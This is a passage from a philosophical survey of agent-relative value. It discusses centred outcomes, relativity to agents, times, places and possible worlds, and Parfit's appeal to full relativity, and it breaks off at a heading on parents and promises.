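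Michael Smith replies by distinguishing outcomes by what makes them good. Suppose a child narrowly escapes a falling tree. Everyone can value the fact that somebody has escaped serious injury, and the child's father can also value the fact that *his* child has. Both facts count in the ranking relative to him, but only the second refers to him. Neutral and relative considerations can then conflict within one person's ranking, and when the agent would have to torture someone, the relative consideration can outweigh the neutral one. Cullity objects that, on this view, an outcome cannot be neutrally best unless somebody ought to prefer it overall. If two equally deserving runners are each trying to win, it is fitting for each to prefer to win, but one might coherently think that a tie would be neutrally best. Smith could answer that a tie has the strongest neutral considerations in its favour,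 though that would change his account of what makes something good into an account of what is best.

Jussi Suikkanen proposes that an outcome is neutrally good if it is good relative to an impartial spectator. This avoids the contradiction, since a spectator and an agent are different evaluators and can rank outcomes differently, and it also allows for the tie. Cullity adds that the spectator must be impartial in a *fitting* way, since a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin is impartial too. This makes the account more plausible but less informative, because we need some idea of what is fair before we can tell what the spectator would prefer.

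These replies seem to show that "better relative to" makes sense, but whether it preserves the attraction of consequentialism is more doubtful. Cullity argues that if someone knows that an act's outcome, including the act itself, is the one most fitting for her to prefer, then no alternative is more worthy of choice and the act must be permissible. But an opponent of consequentialism could accept this and still ask why it is fitting for her to prefer two tortures by other people to one of her own. If the reason is that it would be wrong for her to torture, her ranking depends on that verdict and can't explain it, which was Regan's complaint about his second reading. If there is some other reason, the definition does not supply it.

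### Changing the outcomes instead

Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that consequentialists never needed relative value. Two friends might order different lunches because the waiter gave one a menu of soups and the other a menu of sandwiches. They have different good options even though they judge them by the same standard. Howard thinks that agents likewise choose among different outcomes and can all rank them by the same neutral standard.

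The outcomes differ because they depend on how the agent thinks of them. Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, can make one phone call to save the world. The same man would come whether she called Clark or Superman, but she should call Superman because she reasonably expects more from the outcome she thinks of as "Superman comes". Thinking of something as happening to oneself can make a similar difference. For Franz, "I kill someone" and "Franz kills someone" are different outcomes, even if they describe the same event. Howard assumes that only Franz can have the first-person thought about himself.

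Howard applies this to Schroeder's case of Franz, Hans and Jens, each of whom can prevent the other two from murdering only by committing a murder. With one ordinary ranking, a constraint would imply that each man's murder is worse than the other two murders together, which is inconsistent. Howard instead ranks "I myself kill" below any outcome in which two others kill. Franz must not kill, since that would be the worst outcome available to him. But that outcome's badness gives Hans no reason to kill to prevent it, because Hans can think of it only as a killing by Franz. Everyone shares the ranking, and "better" has its ordinary sense.

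Howard's outcomes are similar to centred outcomes, which contain a marked person and time, though he builds them from first-person thoughts. His view avoids Schroeder's question about the meaning of "good relative to", but it requires the surprising claim that a killing one thinks of as one's own is worse than the same killing thought of as somebody else's. Howard defends the coherence of this claim by comparing outcomes with paintings, since two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty. He infers the claim from constraints and consequentialism together and doesn't try to make it plausible independently of constraints, so his argument can't persuade people who doubt that constraints and consequentialism should be combined.

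## Two formal models of relative value

Howard's first-person outcomes allow everyone to share one ranking. A more general device for the same purpose is the centred outcome, an outcome together with a marked person and time. "I break a promise now" is then a single item for everybody to rank, even though different people bring it about on different days. So there are two ways to build positions into a theory of value:

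- In the many-rankings model, each position has its own ranking, and all the rankings order the same ordinary outcomes.
- In the one-ranking model, all positions share a ranking, and it orders centred outcomes.

### Lewis's centred worlds

In this literature, an ordinary outcome is usually a possible world, a complete way things might be. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argued that worlds alone can't capture everything people believe and want. He imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they live in and every fact about it, but neither knows which god he is.

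Lewis thinks the same is true of desire. The gods might want no world other than their own and still not care which of the two they are. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would have a new desire, but he still wouldn't want a different world.

Lewis found a suitable object for such desires in the work of W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat that wants to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. The same world might contain one such cat on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so the cat can't simply want to be in that world. Quine considered pairing the world with a point in space and time. Lewis suggested pairing it with one of its inhabitants instead, in case two cats could occupy the same place.

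Lewis deals with time by dividing a person into momentary stages. An insomniac may know that he lies awake all through a certain night and still wonder what time it is, because he doesn't know which of his stages is the present one. Each stage belongs to one person at one time, so marking a stage also marks a person and a time. Philosophers often mark the two separately, using a triple ⟨w, t, x⟩ of a world, a time and a person.

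Lewis observed that decision theory hardly changes if probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds. He was writing about belief and desire, but a moral theory can attach value to centred worlds in the same way.

### One killing in both models

Suppose that a gang will kill five people unless Ruth kills a sixth, and that Ines is a bystander. Both accept a theory on which a killing counts 10 against an outcome for the person who commits it and 1 for everybody else. Time makes no difference in this case, so it can be left out for now. In the many-rankings model, the score of a world w relative to a person x is:

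V_x(w) = −(10 × killings by x in w) − (killings by others in w)

| | Ruth kills one | The gang kills five |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to Ruth | −10 | −5 |
| Relative to Ines | −1 | −5 |

Ruth should refrain, because −5 is better than −10. Ines should hope that Ruth kills, and if Ines could either lock Ruth's gun away or leave it alone, she should leave it alone.

The one-ranking model uses the same arithmetic but writes the score as V(w, x), so that the person is part of what has the score. The four centred outcomes form one list, from best to worst:

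- Ruth kills one, with Ines marked: −1
- The gang kills five, with Ruth marked, and the gang kills five, with Ines marked: −5 each
- Ruth kills one, with Ruth marked: −10

The best item on the list isn't available to Ruth, since nothing she does will turn her into Ines. She has to compare the two outcomes in which she is marked, which score −10 and −5, so she should again refrain. Ines compares −1 with −5 and should again leave the gun alone.

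In both models, the weights limit the constraint's force. If the gang were going to kill ten people, Ruth's options would tie, and if it were going to kill eleven, she ought to kill. A theory with an absolute constraint would have to rank one killing by the agent as worse than any number of killings by others.

The general rule for translating between the models is V(w, t, x) = V_{x,t}(w). Holding the marked person and time fixed in the single ranking gives one of the separate rankings. Logicians call this conversion currying. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* illustrates it with a silver medallist on a podium. Saying that she stands in the next-to relation to the gold medallist amounts to saying that she has the property of being next to the gold medallist. Howard grants that the difference between the models may be formally trivial, but he thinks it matters philosophically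 because only the one-ranking model uses "better" in its ordinary sense.

### Whether Ruth and Ines disagree

In the many-rankings model, Ruth and Ines rank the same two worlds in opposite orders without contradicting each other. In the one-ranking model, they both accept every comparison on the list and differ only in which items they can bring about. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) gives an analogy, credited to Michael Smith, in which two runners in a race share the goal of winning, but one achieves it by finishing first herself and the other by finishing first himself.

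Two runners who share this goal are still rivals, though. Similarly, the one-ranking model leaves Ruth and Ines with the same practical conflict as before, because Ines still has reason to hope for a killing that Ruth must not commit.

Changing the model leaves another problem unsolved. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) argues against theories with relative rankings because they can give each person more reason to prefer the result of everyone acting wrongly than the result of everyone acting rightly. It proposes that no moral theory should allow this.

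The weights in Ruth's case violate this requirement. Suppose that three people each face a separate flood that will drown five, that each can stop her own flood only by killing one person, and that a drowning counts 1 for everybody. Each ought to refrain, whatever the others do, because her own killing counts 10 and the five drownings it would prevent count only 5. If all three refrain, fifteen people drown and each scores −15. If all three kill, each scores −10 for her own killing and −2 for the other two, a total of −12. So each should prefer that all three do wrong. The scores are the same with centred outcomes, so a defender of constraints has to answer the objection in either model, perhaps by denying that moral theories have to meet the requirement.

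### Whether the rule is the same for everyone

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Centred propositions and agent-relative value*, argues that the many-rankings model misrepresents constraints. In his example, Alice has made a promise to dance with Bob, but he has promised that he won't dance with her. It would be right for Alice to dance with Bob and wrong for Bob to dance with Alice. If value attaches to ordinary states of affairs, their dancing together must be better relative to Alice and worse relative to Bob, as if they lived under different moralities. Schwarz objects that a theory with constraints "requires the very same thing of everyone." If value attaches to centred outcomes instead, Alice and Bob share one value, that of keeping one's promise.

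Schwarz also considers replacing centred outcomes with haecceities. A person's haecceity is the property of being that very person, and some philosophers use haecceities to explain first-person belief. On this account, Alice's belief that she is late is an ordinary belief about the world that involves her haecceity. Schwarz thinks the account doesn't help with value, even if it works for belief. Alice would value *Alice* keeping her promises and Bob would value *Bob* keeping his, so they would again have different basic values. He concludes that value is "essentially centred".

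This argument is strong against a theory that gives Alice one ranking and Bob another without connecting them, but few defenders of relative value have such a theory in mind. The formula for V_x contains no names and produces everyone's ranking by the same rule, just as "each agent must not kill" gives everyone an aim. Anyone who accepts the formula therefore accepts something universal. Schwarz could reply that the formula is then the basic moral truth, and that it is the one-ranking model in a different notation. That seems correct, but then his point is a reason to state the many-rankings model carefully rather than reject it.

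A single ranking does not guarantee universality either. Lewis uses "property" so broadly that being David Hume is a property, and a ranking of centred outcomes could give extra value to those in which the marked person is Hume. Everyone would share this ranking, even though it favours Hume. To exclude such rankings, we must add the condition that replacing the marked person with someone alike in every relevant respect never changes the score. The many-rankings model can include the same condition by requiring that people in relevantly similar positions have matching rankings.

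### Comparisons between different people

The translation works in Ruth's case because the scores are numbers on a common scale. If each person only ranks outcomes as better or worse, the single ranking contains more information than the separate ones. Ruth ranks refraining above killing, and Ines ranks them the other way round. Including ties, there are thirteen ways to merge these two rankings into one ranking of four centred outcomes, and the separate rankings give no basis for choosing among them.

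Brown thinks this is a serious problem for the one-ranking model. He defines consequentialism as the view that right acts maximise exactly one ranking, and he uses "the good" as a name for whatever they maximise. Ruth never has to choose between an outcome with herself marked and an outcome with Ines marked, so shifting Ines's outcomes up or down the ranking relative to Ruth's doesn't change what anybody ought to do. So if right acts maximise one such ranking, they maximise many, and "the good" fails to pick out a single thing. Brown thinks a theory containing constraints is better understood as giving each person something different to maximise, though he doesn't think constraints are incoherent.

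Howard replies that Brown overlooks outcomes that are options for only one person, such as Franz's killing as Franz himself thinks of it. He adds that using centred worlds obscures this, because others might then have to kill to prevent the worst of them. This worry seems mistaken, since Brown's definition has each person compare only the centred worlds in which she is marked. The reply also doesn't restore uniqueness, because Howard ranks Franz's own killing and Hans's own killing as equally bad but could rank either one lower without changing anyone's duties.

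A better answer is to reject the demand for uniqueness. Brown needs uniqueness because he defines "the good" by its role in the theory. Someone who uses "good" in its ordinary sense, as Howard does, can hold that one of the thirteen lists is correct even though no choice between known outcomes would reveal which one.

Howard offers an argument about which list is correct. He adds a bystander, Klaus, to the case in which Franz, Hans and Jens can each prevent two murders by committing one. Relative to Klaus, one murder by Jens is better than two by Hans and Franz. Relative to Jens, those two murders are better than one of his own. So a murder by Jens is better relative to Klaus than relative to Jens. In Ruth's case, the corresponding steps are that −1 is better than −5 and −5 is better than −10. Howard assumes that two murders by others have the same value relative to Klaus as relative to Jens.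 In terms of centred outcomes, the murders centred on Klaus and the same murders centred on Jens are different items, so treating them as equal is already a comparison between people. The assumption is natural, but Brown questions what such comparisons mean.

### Not knowing who or when one is

James Dreier used pairs of worlds and people to model constraints in *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011). According to Howard, Dreier argues in *Two Models of Agent-Centered Value* (2020) that a ranking of centred outcomes contains strictly more information than relative rankings do, and that the extra information isn't "junk". Dreier's cases concern people who are uncertain about their own position.

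Lewis gives a simple example of how such uncertainty affects a decision. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, has worked out that he is either on an upper floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a lower floor of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He also knows that an amnesiac is lost in each. Each man can go up or down, which makes four possible worlds, and Lingens could be either man in each, which makes eight cases. If both men go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't. Those two cases, one good for Lingens and one bad, belong to the same world, so a list of worlds can't represent his decision.

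Moral decisions can have the same structure. Suppose a woman wakes with amnesia, knowing only that she is either Ruth or Ines. There is a switch in front of her. If she is Ruth, it will kill the sixth person. If she is Ines, it will unlock a door and let Ruth out to kill him. Either way, if she uses the switch, Ruth kills one person, and if she doesn't, the gang kills five.

If she thinks she is equally likely to be either woman, the expected score of using the switch is −5.5, halfway between −10 and −1. Leaving it alone scores −5 in both cases, so she should leave it alone. She should use it only if the probability that she is Ruth is below four ninths.

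Doubling all of Ines's scores leaves her ranking unchanged, and she would make the same choices if she knew who she was. But for the woman with amnesia, using the switch now has an expected score of −6 and leaving it alone has −7.5, so she should use it. Separate rankings therefore can't settle what she should do without a way to compare the size of a loss on Ruth's ranking with the size of a loss on Ines's. This is a good reason to think that some of the extra information is useful. It doesn't refute Brown, who considers only what is right given the actual outcomes, not the agent's probabilities.

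The example doesn't justify all of the extra information, however. If we add 100 to each of Ines's scores instead of doubling them, both options improve by 50 and the woman should still leave the switch alone. Whether an outcome with Ines marked is better than one with Ruth marked would matter only in stranger cases, where the woman's choice affected how likely she was to be Ines or Ruth.

Uncertainty about the time works the same way. Someone who gives priority to promises due now but has lost track of the day doesn't know whether to use Monday's ranking or Tuesday's. Parfit's hospital patient is also uncertain about his position. He could know everything that happened to both patients on the ward, and when, without knowing which of them he is. His hope that his operation is over can be a preference between two centred outcomes in one world, but not a hope about which world is actual.

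Howard doubts that centred worlds fully capture first-person thought. He adapts John Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is Hume. Heimson sees himself in a mirror, takes the reflection for a stranger, and decides that this man believes he is Hume. He is in denial, though, and doesn't think that he himself believes this. If one represents both attitudes by worlds with Heimson marked, he seems both to hold and to lack the same belief. Lewis can reply that Heimson ascribes to himself only the property of *looking at* a man who believes he is Hume. But this reply relies on the notion of ascribing a property to oneself, so Howard seems right that triples alone are not enough. For the woman with amnesia, the marked person must be whoever she might herself be, and not just somebody she is thinking about.

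### Adding another index

In the many-rankings model, a new index multiplies the number of rankings. Three people and two times give six rankings, and adding an index with two values gives twelve. The one-ranking model still has one ranking, but it orders quadruples instead of triples, and there are more of them. The translation rule works as before and moves the new index from the label on V to the brackets after it.

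The extra place could mark a patient. A centred outcome with one marked person corresponds to a property that person might have, such as breaking a promise. With a second marked person, it corresponds to a relation, such as breaking a promise *to* somebody. But each of Alfred's options this evening would then correspond to six centred outcomes, one for each colleague, and he would need a rule for combining their scores, as he does with directed duties. A ranking relative to a possible world raises a different problem, because the triple already contains a world as the thing to be evaluated.

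## Places and possible worlds as indices

"I" and "now" refer to different people and times depending on who says them and when. "Here" and "actually" work similarly for places and possible worlds. A rule might therefore give people different aims in different places or worlds, as some rules do for different agents and times. James Dreier examined both possibilities in *World-Centered Value* (2019). According to Hammerton, Dreier rejects relativity to places but thinks relativity to worlds is a useful idea.

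### Helping people nearby

The best candidate for a place-relative rule is a duty to help people who are close by. Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, says the usual question is whether we have a stronger duty to aid near strangers than far ones just because they are near, all else being equal. In two of Kamm's cases, many children are drowning, and a traveller in a foreign country can save one of them by putting the $500 he is carrying into a machine that operates rescue equipment. Nobody else can help. In one case the children are next to him, and in the other they are in a distant part of the country. Many people think keeping the money is worse in the first case.

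Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, Kamm disagrees because she thinks that what is close looms larger from a human perspective, and that morality allows people to act from that perspective.

Dreier suggests that a view like Kamm's would support relativity to places. Hammerton replies that a fact about someone's position can matter morally without making a rule relative. Everyone, wherever they are, can value each agent giving priority to people near her, just as everyone can value parents caring for their own children.

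Kamm might want a stronger duty than this. Suppose the traveller could ignore the child in front of him and thereby get two other people to rescue children near them. Someone who thinks he must not do this needs an agent-relative rule, such as "x must at t act such that [x gives priority to the strangers near x at t]". But even this rule has no place variable in its brackets.

One could add a place variable by writing "for all agents x, times t and places p, if x is at p at t, then x must at t act such that [x gives priority to the strangers near p]". The condition that x is at p at t would then help determine what x must achieve, so it belongs inside the brackets, with p replaced by "the place where x is at t". The agent and the time together determine the place, so for a person deciding what to do, "here" never varies independently of "I" and "now".

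A truly location-relative view would make place matter in itself. Imagine that Ana is in Lisbon and Ben is in Lima, each beside a drowning child, and that only one of them will help the child nearby. Carla, who is in Lisbon but can't help either child, wonders whether to hope that Ana or Ben will help. On a location-relative view, she should hope that Ana will, just because she and Ana are in the same place. If she flew to Lima, she should start hoping that Ben will. Hammerton finds such judgments implausible and points out that Kamm's arguments don't rely on them. He knows of no other reason to accept relativity to places.

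The rules at issue in policy debates where distance seems to matter don't depend on where the person judging them is. Hartford observes that if nearness strengthens duties, the countries that owe refugees most are the nearest ones, which may not be the ones best able to help. Refugees would also have a reason to make dangerous journeys, since arriving would strengthen their claims. These are serious objections to giving weight to distance, but a Norwegian and a Greek can still agree that Greece owes more to people at the Greek border.

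### Two populations, each better from the inside

Dreier's main example of relativity to worlds is a choice about whether to create more people. In a version with numbers added, ten people can either have a welfare of 10 each or bring ten new people into existence. If they create the new people, everyone will have to share the same resources, so the original ten will have 9 each and the new ten will have 8 each.

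Suppose only people who exist count. In the smaller world, the original ten have lost nothing and the other ten never exist, so nobody is worse off for not having been born. Pummer says in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* that there can be no "ghostly" complaints against not creating happy people. But in the larger world the new ten do exist, and their good lives count.

Let V_u(w) be the value of world w judged from inside world u. One way to calculate it is to add up the welfare in w of everyone who exists in u, counting 0 for anyone who is missing from w:

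| | Ten people at 10 | Ten at 9 and ten at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from the smaller world | 100 | 90 |
| Judged from the larger world | 100 | 170 |

Each option is better when judged from inside the world that it creates. The corresponding rule in canonical form, with an outer variable u for the world, is "x must at t in u bring it about, as far as x can, that [the people who exist in u have as much welfare as possible]". This rule is relative to worlds but not to agents or times. A centred outcome contains only the world to be ranked, but the rule also needs a second world to determine whose welfare counts.

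Counting a missing person as 0 assumes that a happy life can be better for someone than never existing. Jan Narveson denied this, as John Broome recounts in Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994). If Narveson is right, the new ten have nothing at stake even if they exist, so the comparison is 100 against 90 from either world and there is no relativity. Spencer defends the assumption in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* by comparing interests with preferences. A miserable person can prefer a world in which she never exists, although she would have no preferences there. Spencer thinks a world can similarly serve her actual interests better even if she would have no interests there.

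Other philosophers deny that only people who exist count. Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, argues that merely possible people matter too. If they do, the example gives much less reason to let the ranking vary between worlds.

### What Dreier uses the idea for

Dreier claims that world-relative value explains how people should feel about a choice afterwards. In the population example, they can be glad whichever option they chose. Spencer describes a less symmetrical case, in which somebody can create a happy person called Joy without affecting anyone else. If Joy exists, it is fitting to be glad that she does. If she doesn't, neither gladness nor regret is fitting. World-relative rankings fit this pattern, since creating Joy is better relative to the world where she exists, while the two options tie relative to the world where she doesn't. But this supports the rankings only if gladness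 is a good guide to value. Elizabeth Harman and Kieran Setiya have argued that people can rightly be glad of choices they ought not to have made. Attachment to someone who now exists, rather than the value of the choice, might explain their gladness.

A second use of world-relative rankings concerns prohibition dilemmas, in which every option is forbidden. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5pm. Some people think whatever David does is wrong, but consequentialists have trouble agreeing, because on an ordinary complete ranking of outcomes at least one option is as good as any other. With world-relative rankings, however, calling the friend could rank higher in the world where David calls his wife, and vice versa. According to Hammerton, Dreier thinks this kind of relativity makes sense of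 a strategy Portmore had used to fit such dilemmas into consequentialism.

Whether the result is a prohibition dilemma depends on which ranking determines what is permissible. If we judge all the options from the actual world, David is permitted to make whichever of the two calls he doesn't make. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, calls this a variance dilemma. If we judge each option from the world it would create, David has no permissible option, so he faces a prohibition dilemma.

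In either case the rankings need a justification. Suikkanen considers several ways for consequentialists to accommodate dilemmas, and argues that each either implies that there are dilemmas in the wrong cases or relies on assumptions that have no independent support. It is hard to see why calling the friend should become better just because David is calling his wife.

Dreier's third use is to explain comparisons that seem to make "better than" intransitive. Temkin (2014) holds that some of our most important ideals are essentially comparative, which means roughly that the factors relevant to judging an outcome depend on what one compares it with. If so, A might be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Broome discusses an example about parents who have one child and are considering a second:

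- A: the first child has a welfare of 5, and there is no second child.
- B: the first child has 6 and the second has 1.
- C: both children have 4.

If we count only the children who exist in both outcomes being compared, B is better than A because 6 is more than 5, and A is better than C because 5 is more than 4. But C seems better than B, since it has the higher total, 8 against 7, and divides it equally. Broome argues that these can't all be judgments about which is better. "Better" is the comparative of "good", and the comparative of any property is transitive. "To the left of" can go in a circle around a dinner table, but it isn't the comparative of any property.

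World-relative rankings avoid the circle. From A, where only the first child counts, the order from best to worst is B, A, C. From B or C, where both children count, it is C, B, A. Each ranking is transitive, and the circle arises only because "A is better than C" comes from the first ranking and "C is better than B" from the second. This seems the most useful of the three applications, although people who reject Temkin's conclusion may not need it. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that essentially comparative value gives very limited support to intransitivity.

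### Choosing before one knows which world is actual

Hammerton notes that relativity to worlds, unlike relativity to agents and times, seems irrelevant to deciding what to do. Ruth can find out that she is Ruth, and what time it is, before she decides whether to kill. But nobody can find out which of the available worlds is actual before choosing, because that depends on the choice. It doesn't help the ten people deciding whether to create ten more to know that each option is best relative to the world it would bring about.

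Krister Bykvist, whom Spencer quotes, gives a related objection to theories on which an act's rightness depends on whether the agent performs it. To apply such a theory, the agent would have to know what she was going to do, and then there would be no point in deliberating.

Spencer concedes that this limits deliberation but denies that it makes such theories useless. An agent can ask whether each option would be permissible if she chose it, without predicting her choice. Suppose the ten people have a third option, in which they have 9 each and the new ten have 3 each. By the ranking that holds in that world, this option scores 120, but giving the same new people 8 each scores 170. The third option would therefore be impermissible if chosen, so the ten can discard it before they know which world is actual. Each of the other two would be permissible if chosen, and the ten must simply pick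 one. Spencer compares them to Buridan's ass, which must choose between two equally good bales of hay.

Judging an option from its own world also corrects a mistake in theories that use only the actual world's ranking. Misery is a possible person whose life would be wretched. If nobody creates her, she doesn't count in that ranking, so creating her ranks no worse than not creating her. These theories therefore permit people to create Misery as long as they don't do it. Spencer thinks no such permission can exist, since whatever makes an act permissible must still hold if the agent performs it. In Spencer's theory, stable actualism, an option is permissible only if it is best from both the actual world and the world that would result from it.

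If the only options are to create Misery or to create someone equally miserable, neither passes this test. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, used problems like this to argue against theories that count only actual people. In a passage Spencer quotes, Hare says the agent would know in advance that whatever she was about to do was what she ought not to do. Spencer's theory gives no verdict in such cases and needs another rule for them. One possible rule is to choose the option that, judged from its own world, falls least short of the best alternative. Under this rule, the agent may create either person if they would be equally miserable, but must create the less miserable one if they would not.

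Such cases also arise outside population ethics. Spencer imagines someone who can adopt one of two children, A or B, and who would benefit B slightly more. Suppose parents may favour their own children. Then if she adopts A, adopting A is permissible, since A is her child. If she adopts B, it would have been wrong to adopt A. The relativity to worlds arises from an agent-relative permission, because her choice determines which child is hers.

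Gustafsson raises a more serious problem, about sequences of choices. An agent can stop now, in which case only Alice will exist, with a welfare of 2, or go on to a second choice. There she can either give Alice 1 and create Bob with 7, or give Alice 3 and not create Bob. If she reached the second choice, she would create Bob. He would then be actual, so he would count, and a total of 8 is better than 3. She foresees this at the first choice, and in fact stops. Only Alice is actual, so only Alice counts, and 2 is better than 1. According to the theory, the agent should therefore stop, although she could have gone on and given Alice 3 without creating Bob.

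Spencer's stricter test doesn't help, because stopping is best relative to the world where she stops, and creating Bob is best relative to the world where she creates him. The better sequence would also have been acceptable under the theory if she had been going to follow it, but the theory gives her no reason to switch to it. Sita's time-relative rule also left her worse off by its own standard, but Chang benefited, whereas stopping with Alice at 2 benefits nobody.

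## Parfit's argument that all indices must be treated alike

If the indices are independent, a theory can be relative to agents and perhaps to times without being relative to places or worlds. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that at least agents and times must be treated alike, so a theory that gives special weight to the person acting must also give special weight to the time when she acts. He calls this the appeal to full relativity and uses it against the old idea that it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself.

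### Three theories and one choice

The argument compares three theories about what people have most reason to do. Suppose that a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the desires of the person living it. In each theory, x has most reason at t to bring it about, as far as x can, that [...], and only the words in the brackets differ:

- **Neutral theory:** there is maximal fulfilment of the desires that everyone has at all times.
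- **Self-interest theory:** there is maximal fulfilment of the desires that x has at all times.
- **Present-aim theory:** there is maximal fulfilment of the desires that x has at t.

Nadia has won some money and can use it in three ways. Knowing the facts and thinking clearly, she now most wants to make a film with it. If she saves the money, it will fulfil more of her desires in old age, when she will no longer care about films. If she gives it to a clinic, it will do even more for strangers.

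| | Her desires now | Her later desires | Other people's desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the film | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the money | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fund the clinic | 0 | 0 | 30 |

On the neutral theory, all three columns count, so Nadia should fund the clinic. On the self-interest theory, only the first two count, so she should save. On the present-aim theory, only the first counts, so she should make the film. The self-interest theory lies between the others because it is relative to agents but neutral about times. Parfit calls it incompletely relative, whereas the present-aim theory is fully relative.

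The present-aim theory does not require people to care only about the present. If Nadia cared most about her old age, it would imply that she should save, and if she cared most about the strangers, that she should fund the clinic. Parfit contrasts it with a theory on which everyone should improve the quality of his present state of mind. Suppose a man is in agony that will end for ever in a minute. If he presses a button, the agony will stop at once, but it will return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. On the theory about present states of mind he should press the button, which Parfit thinks absurd. On the present-aim theory he should leave it alone if he cares about the next fifty years.

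Parfit favours a critical version of the present-aim theory, on which some desires are irrational and reason may require others. One of his examples of irrationality is a man who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, just because the agony would be on a Tuesday.

### From "I" and "now" to full relativity

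Henry Sidgwick had already raised a similar challenge in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that if an egoist may ask a utilitarian why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, one may also ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later.

Parfit finds two arguments in this passage. One depends on David Hume's view that the lasting "I" is a fiction, so that a person's life is only a series of connected experiences. Sidgwick rejected Hume's view, which may be why he did not develop the challenge. Parfit's other argument needs no view about personal identity:

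1. The word "I" refers to a particular person in the same way as the word "now" refers to a particular time.
2. Anyone deciding what to do is asking "What shall I do now?"
3. So a theory about reasons ought to treat "I" and "now" alike.
4. The self-interest theory allows the agent to single out himself but not the time of acting.
5. So we should reject it.

He admits that the analogy is only formal, since times do not resemble people in other ways.

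The appeal contains three claims of increasing strength. The first is that reasons *can* be relative to an agent at a time if they can be relative at all. The second is that they *must* be relative to both agents and times or to neither. The third turns this into a test, which adds "now" to a claim that contains "I" but not "now". If the two claims conflict, we must reject the original. If they do not, anyone who accepts the original must accept the new claim too. For example, an egoist who refuses to fund the clinic relies on the claim "I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine." By the test, he must also accept "I can rationally now ignore desires that are not mine now", which would allow Nadia to ignore the desires of her old age.

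Parfit compares the egoist's position to a war on two fronts. The egoist objects to the neutral theory that he is not the whole of humanity and may act from his own point of view. A present-aim theorist can then ask why he may not act from his *present* point of view. If the egoist answers that reason requires impartiality between times, the neutral theorist will ask why it does not also require impartiality between people.

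The egoist's objection that the present-aim theory defeats itself can also be made against egoism. Thomas Nagel complained that on such a theory a person might have reason to lay traps for his future self. Parfit concedes that someone who always acts on his present aims may achieve less over time than he could have. But he replies that a community of egoists may also do worse, even by egoistic standards, than a community of moral people. He concludes that these objections, if they succeed, support the neutral theory and not egoism.

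### Whether the argument covers places

According to Hammerton, Parfit applies the analogy only to agents and times, presumably because he was unaware that relativity to places and worlds was possible. This isn't quite right about places, since Parfit writes that "here" is also analogous to "I", and imagines protesting to an adviser who escaped from a less hostile environment, "But what should I do *here*?" He leaves places out because nobody can be in two places at once, so "here" adds nothing once we know who is acting and when. In an endnote he imagines dividing his mind so that each half works separately. His reasons would then have to be relative to a third thing, because he would need to ask what he is to do now *in this half* of his mind.

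Hammerton argues that if the analogy works, it must extend to places and worlds, so a theory must be relative to all four indices or neutral about all four. Since location-relative judgments are deeply counterintuitive, the appeal would push people towards fully neutral theories. He adds that this should worry philosophers who use the appeal to show that Raskolnikov must not kill one person today to prevent his own later killings, because they usually defend constraints on the basis of common sense, which conflicts with a fully relative theory.

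Parfit's remark about "here" suggests a reply. If a theory needs only enough indices to identify the position of the person deciding, an agent and a time are sufficient. The theory then needs no index for places, or for worlds, since nobody can know before choosing which of the available worlds is actual. The appeal would then not require anyone in Lisbon to hope that a child drowning in Lisbon gets help rather than one drowning in Lima.

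But this reply explains only why a theory needs no separate index for places, not why someone who may give special weight to herself may not also give special weight to wherever she is. Parfit describes a man who cares greatly about strangers within a mile of his home and very little about those a mile and a quarter away, and he calls this pattern of concern irrational. He objects partly because a mile is an arbitrary limit, and he does not object to caring more about one's own community. Still, he does not treat the likeness between "I" and "here" as any defence of the man, so he needs some reason beyond grammar to think that the likeness between "I" and "now" matters more.

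### What the deliberating question shows

The step from the question "What shall I do now?" to equal treatment seems to be the weakest in the argument. Whoever asks the question is some agent x at some time t, but in the canonical form these variables are already outside the brackets of every rule. The self-interest theory fully answers the question, since it implies that Nadia should save the money now. The argument also requires treating x and t alike *inside* the brackets, and the question is no reason to do that.

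Parfit himself says that even people who share an aim can have reasons to do different things at different times and places, because they are able to do different things. He sets this kind of relativity aside as irrelevant, yet it is the only kind that follows from the fact that every decision is made by someone at some time. In a related objection, Hammerton asks why persons, times, places and worlds must all be treated alike just because they are all relevant to deciding what to do. If there are independent grounds for relativity to one and neutrality about another, he sees no reason to reject the mixture.

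The weakest of the three claims, that reasons can be relative to times, has better support. Suppose that for fifty years a man works to save Venice and pays into a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours, and neither desire is conditional on his continuing to have it. Then a new passion makes him lose interest in the city. If all the desires of his life count equally, he may be irrational to stop paying, though he does not want to pay and never will again. Parfit thinks this conclusion may embarrass the self-interest theorist. If the theorist says that desires do not count once they are past, he can no longer claim that it does not matter *when* someone has a desire.

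In Nagel's example, a young man who now values spontaneity and frequent risks predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit points out that on the self-interest theory he must give his future values the same weight as his present ones, even if he thinks them worthless. He would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his middle-aged self. It seems right that he may act on the values he now accepts. This supports some relativity to times when someone's values change, but it does not show that a person may neglect her future whenever she does not care about it. If Nadia will simply be cold and hungry in old age, no change in her values explains why that should count for less.

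### Parents and promises

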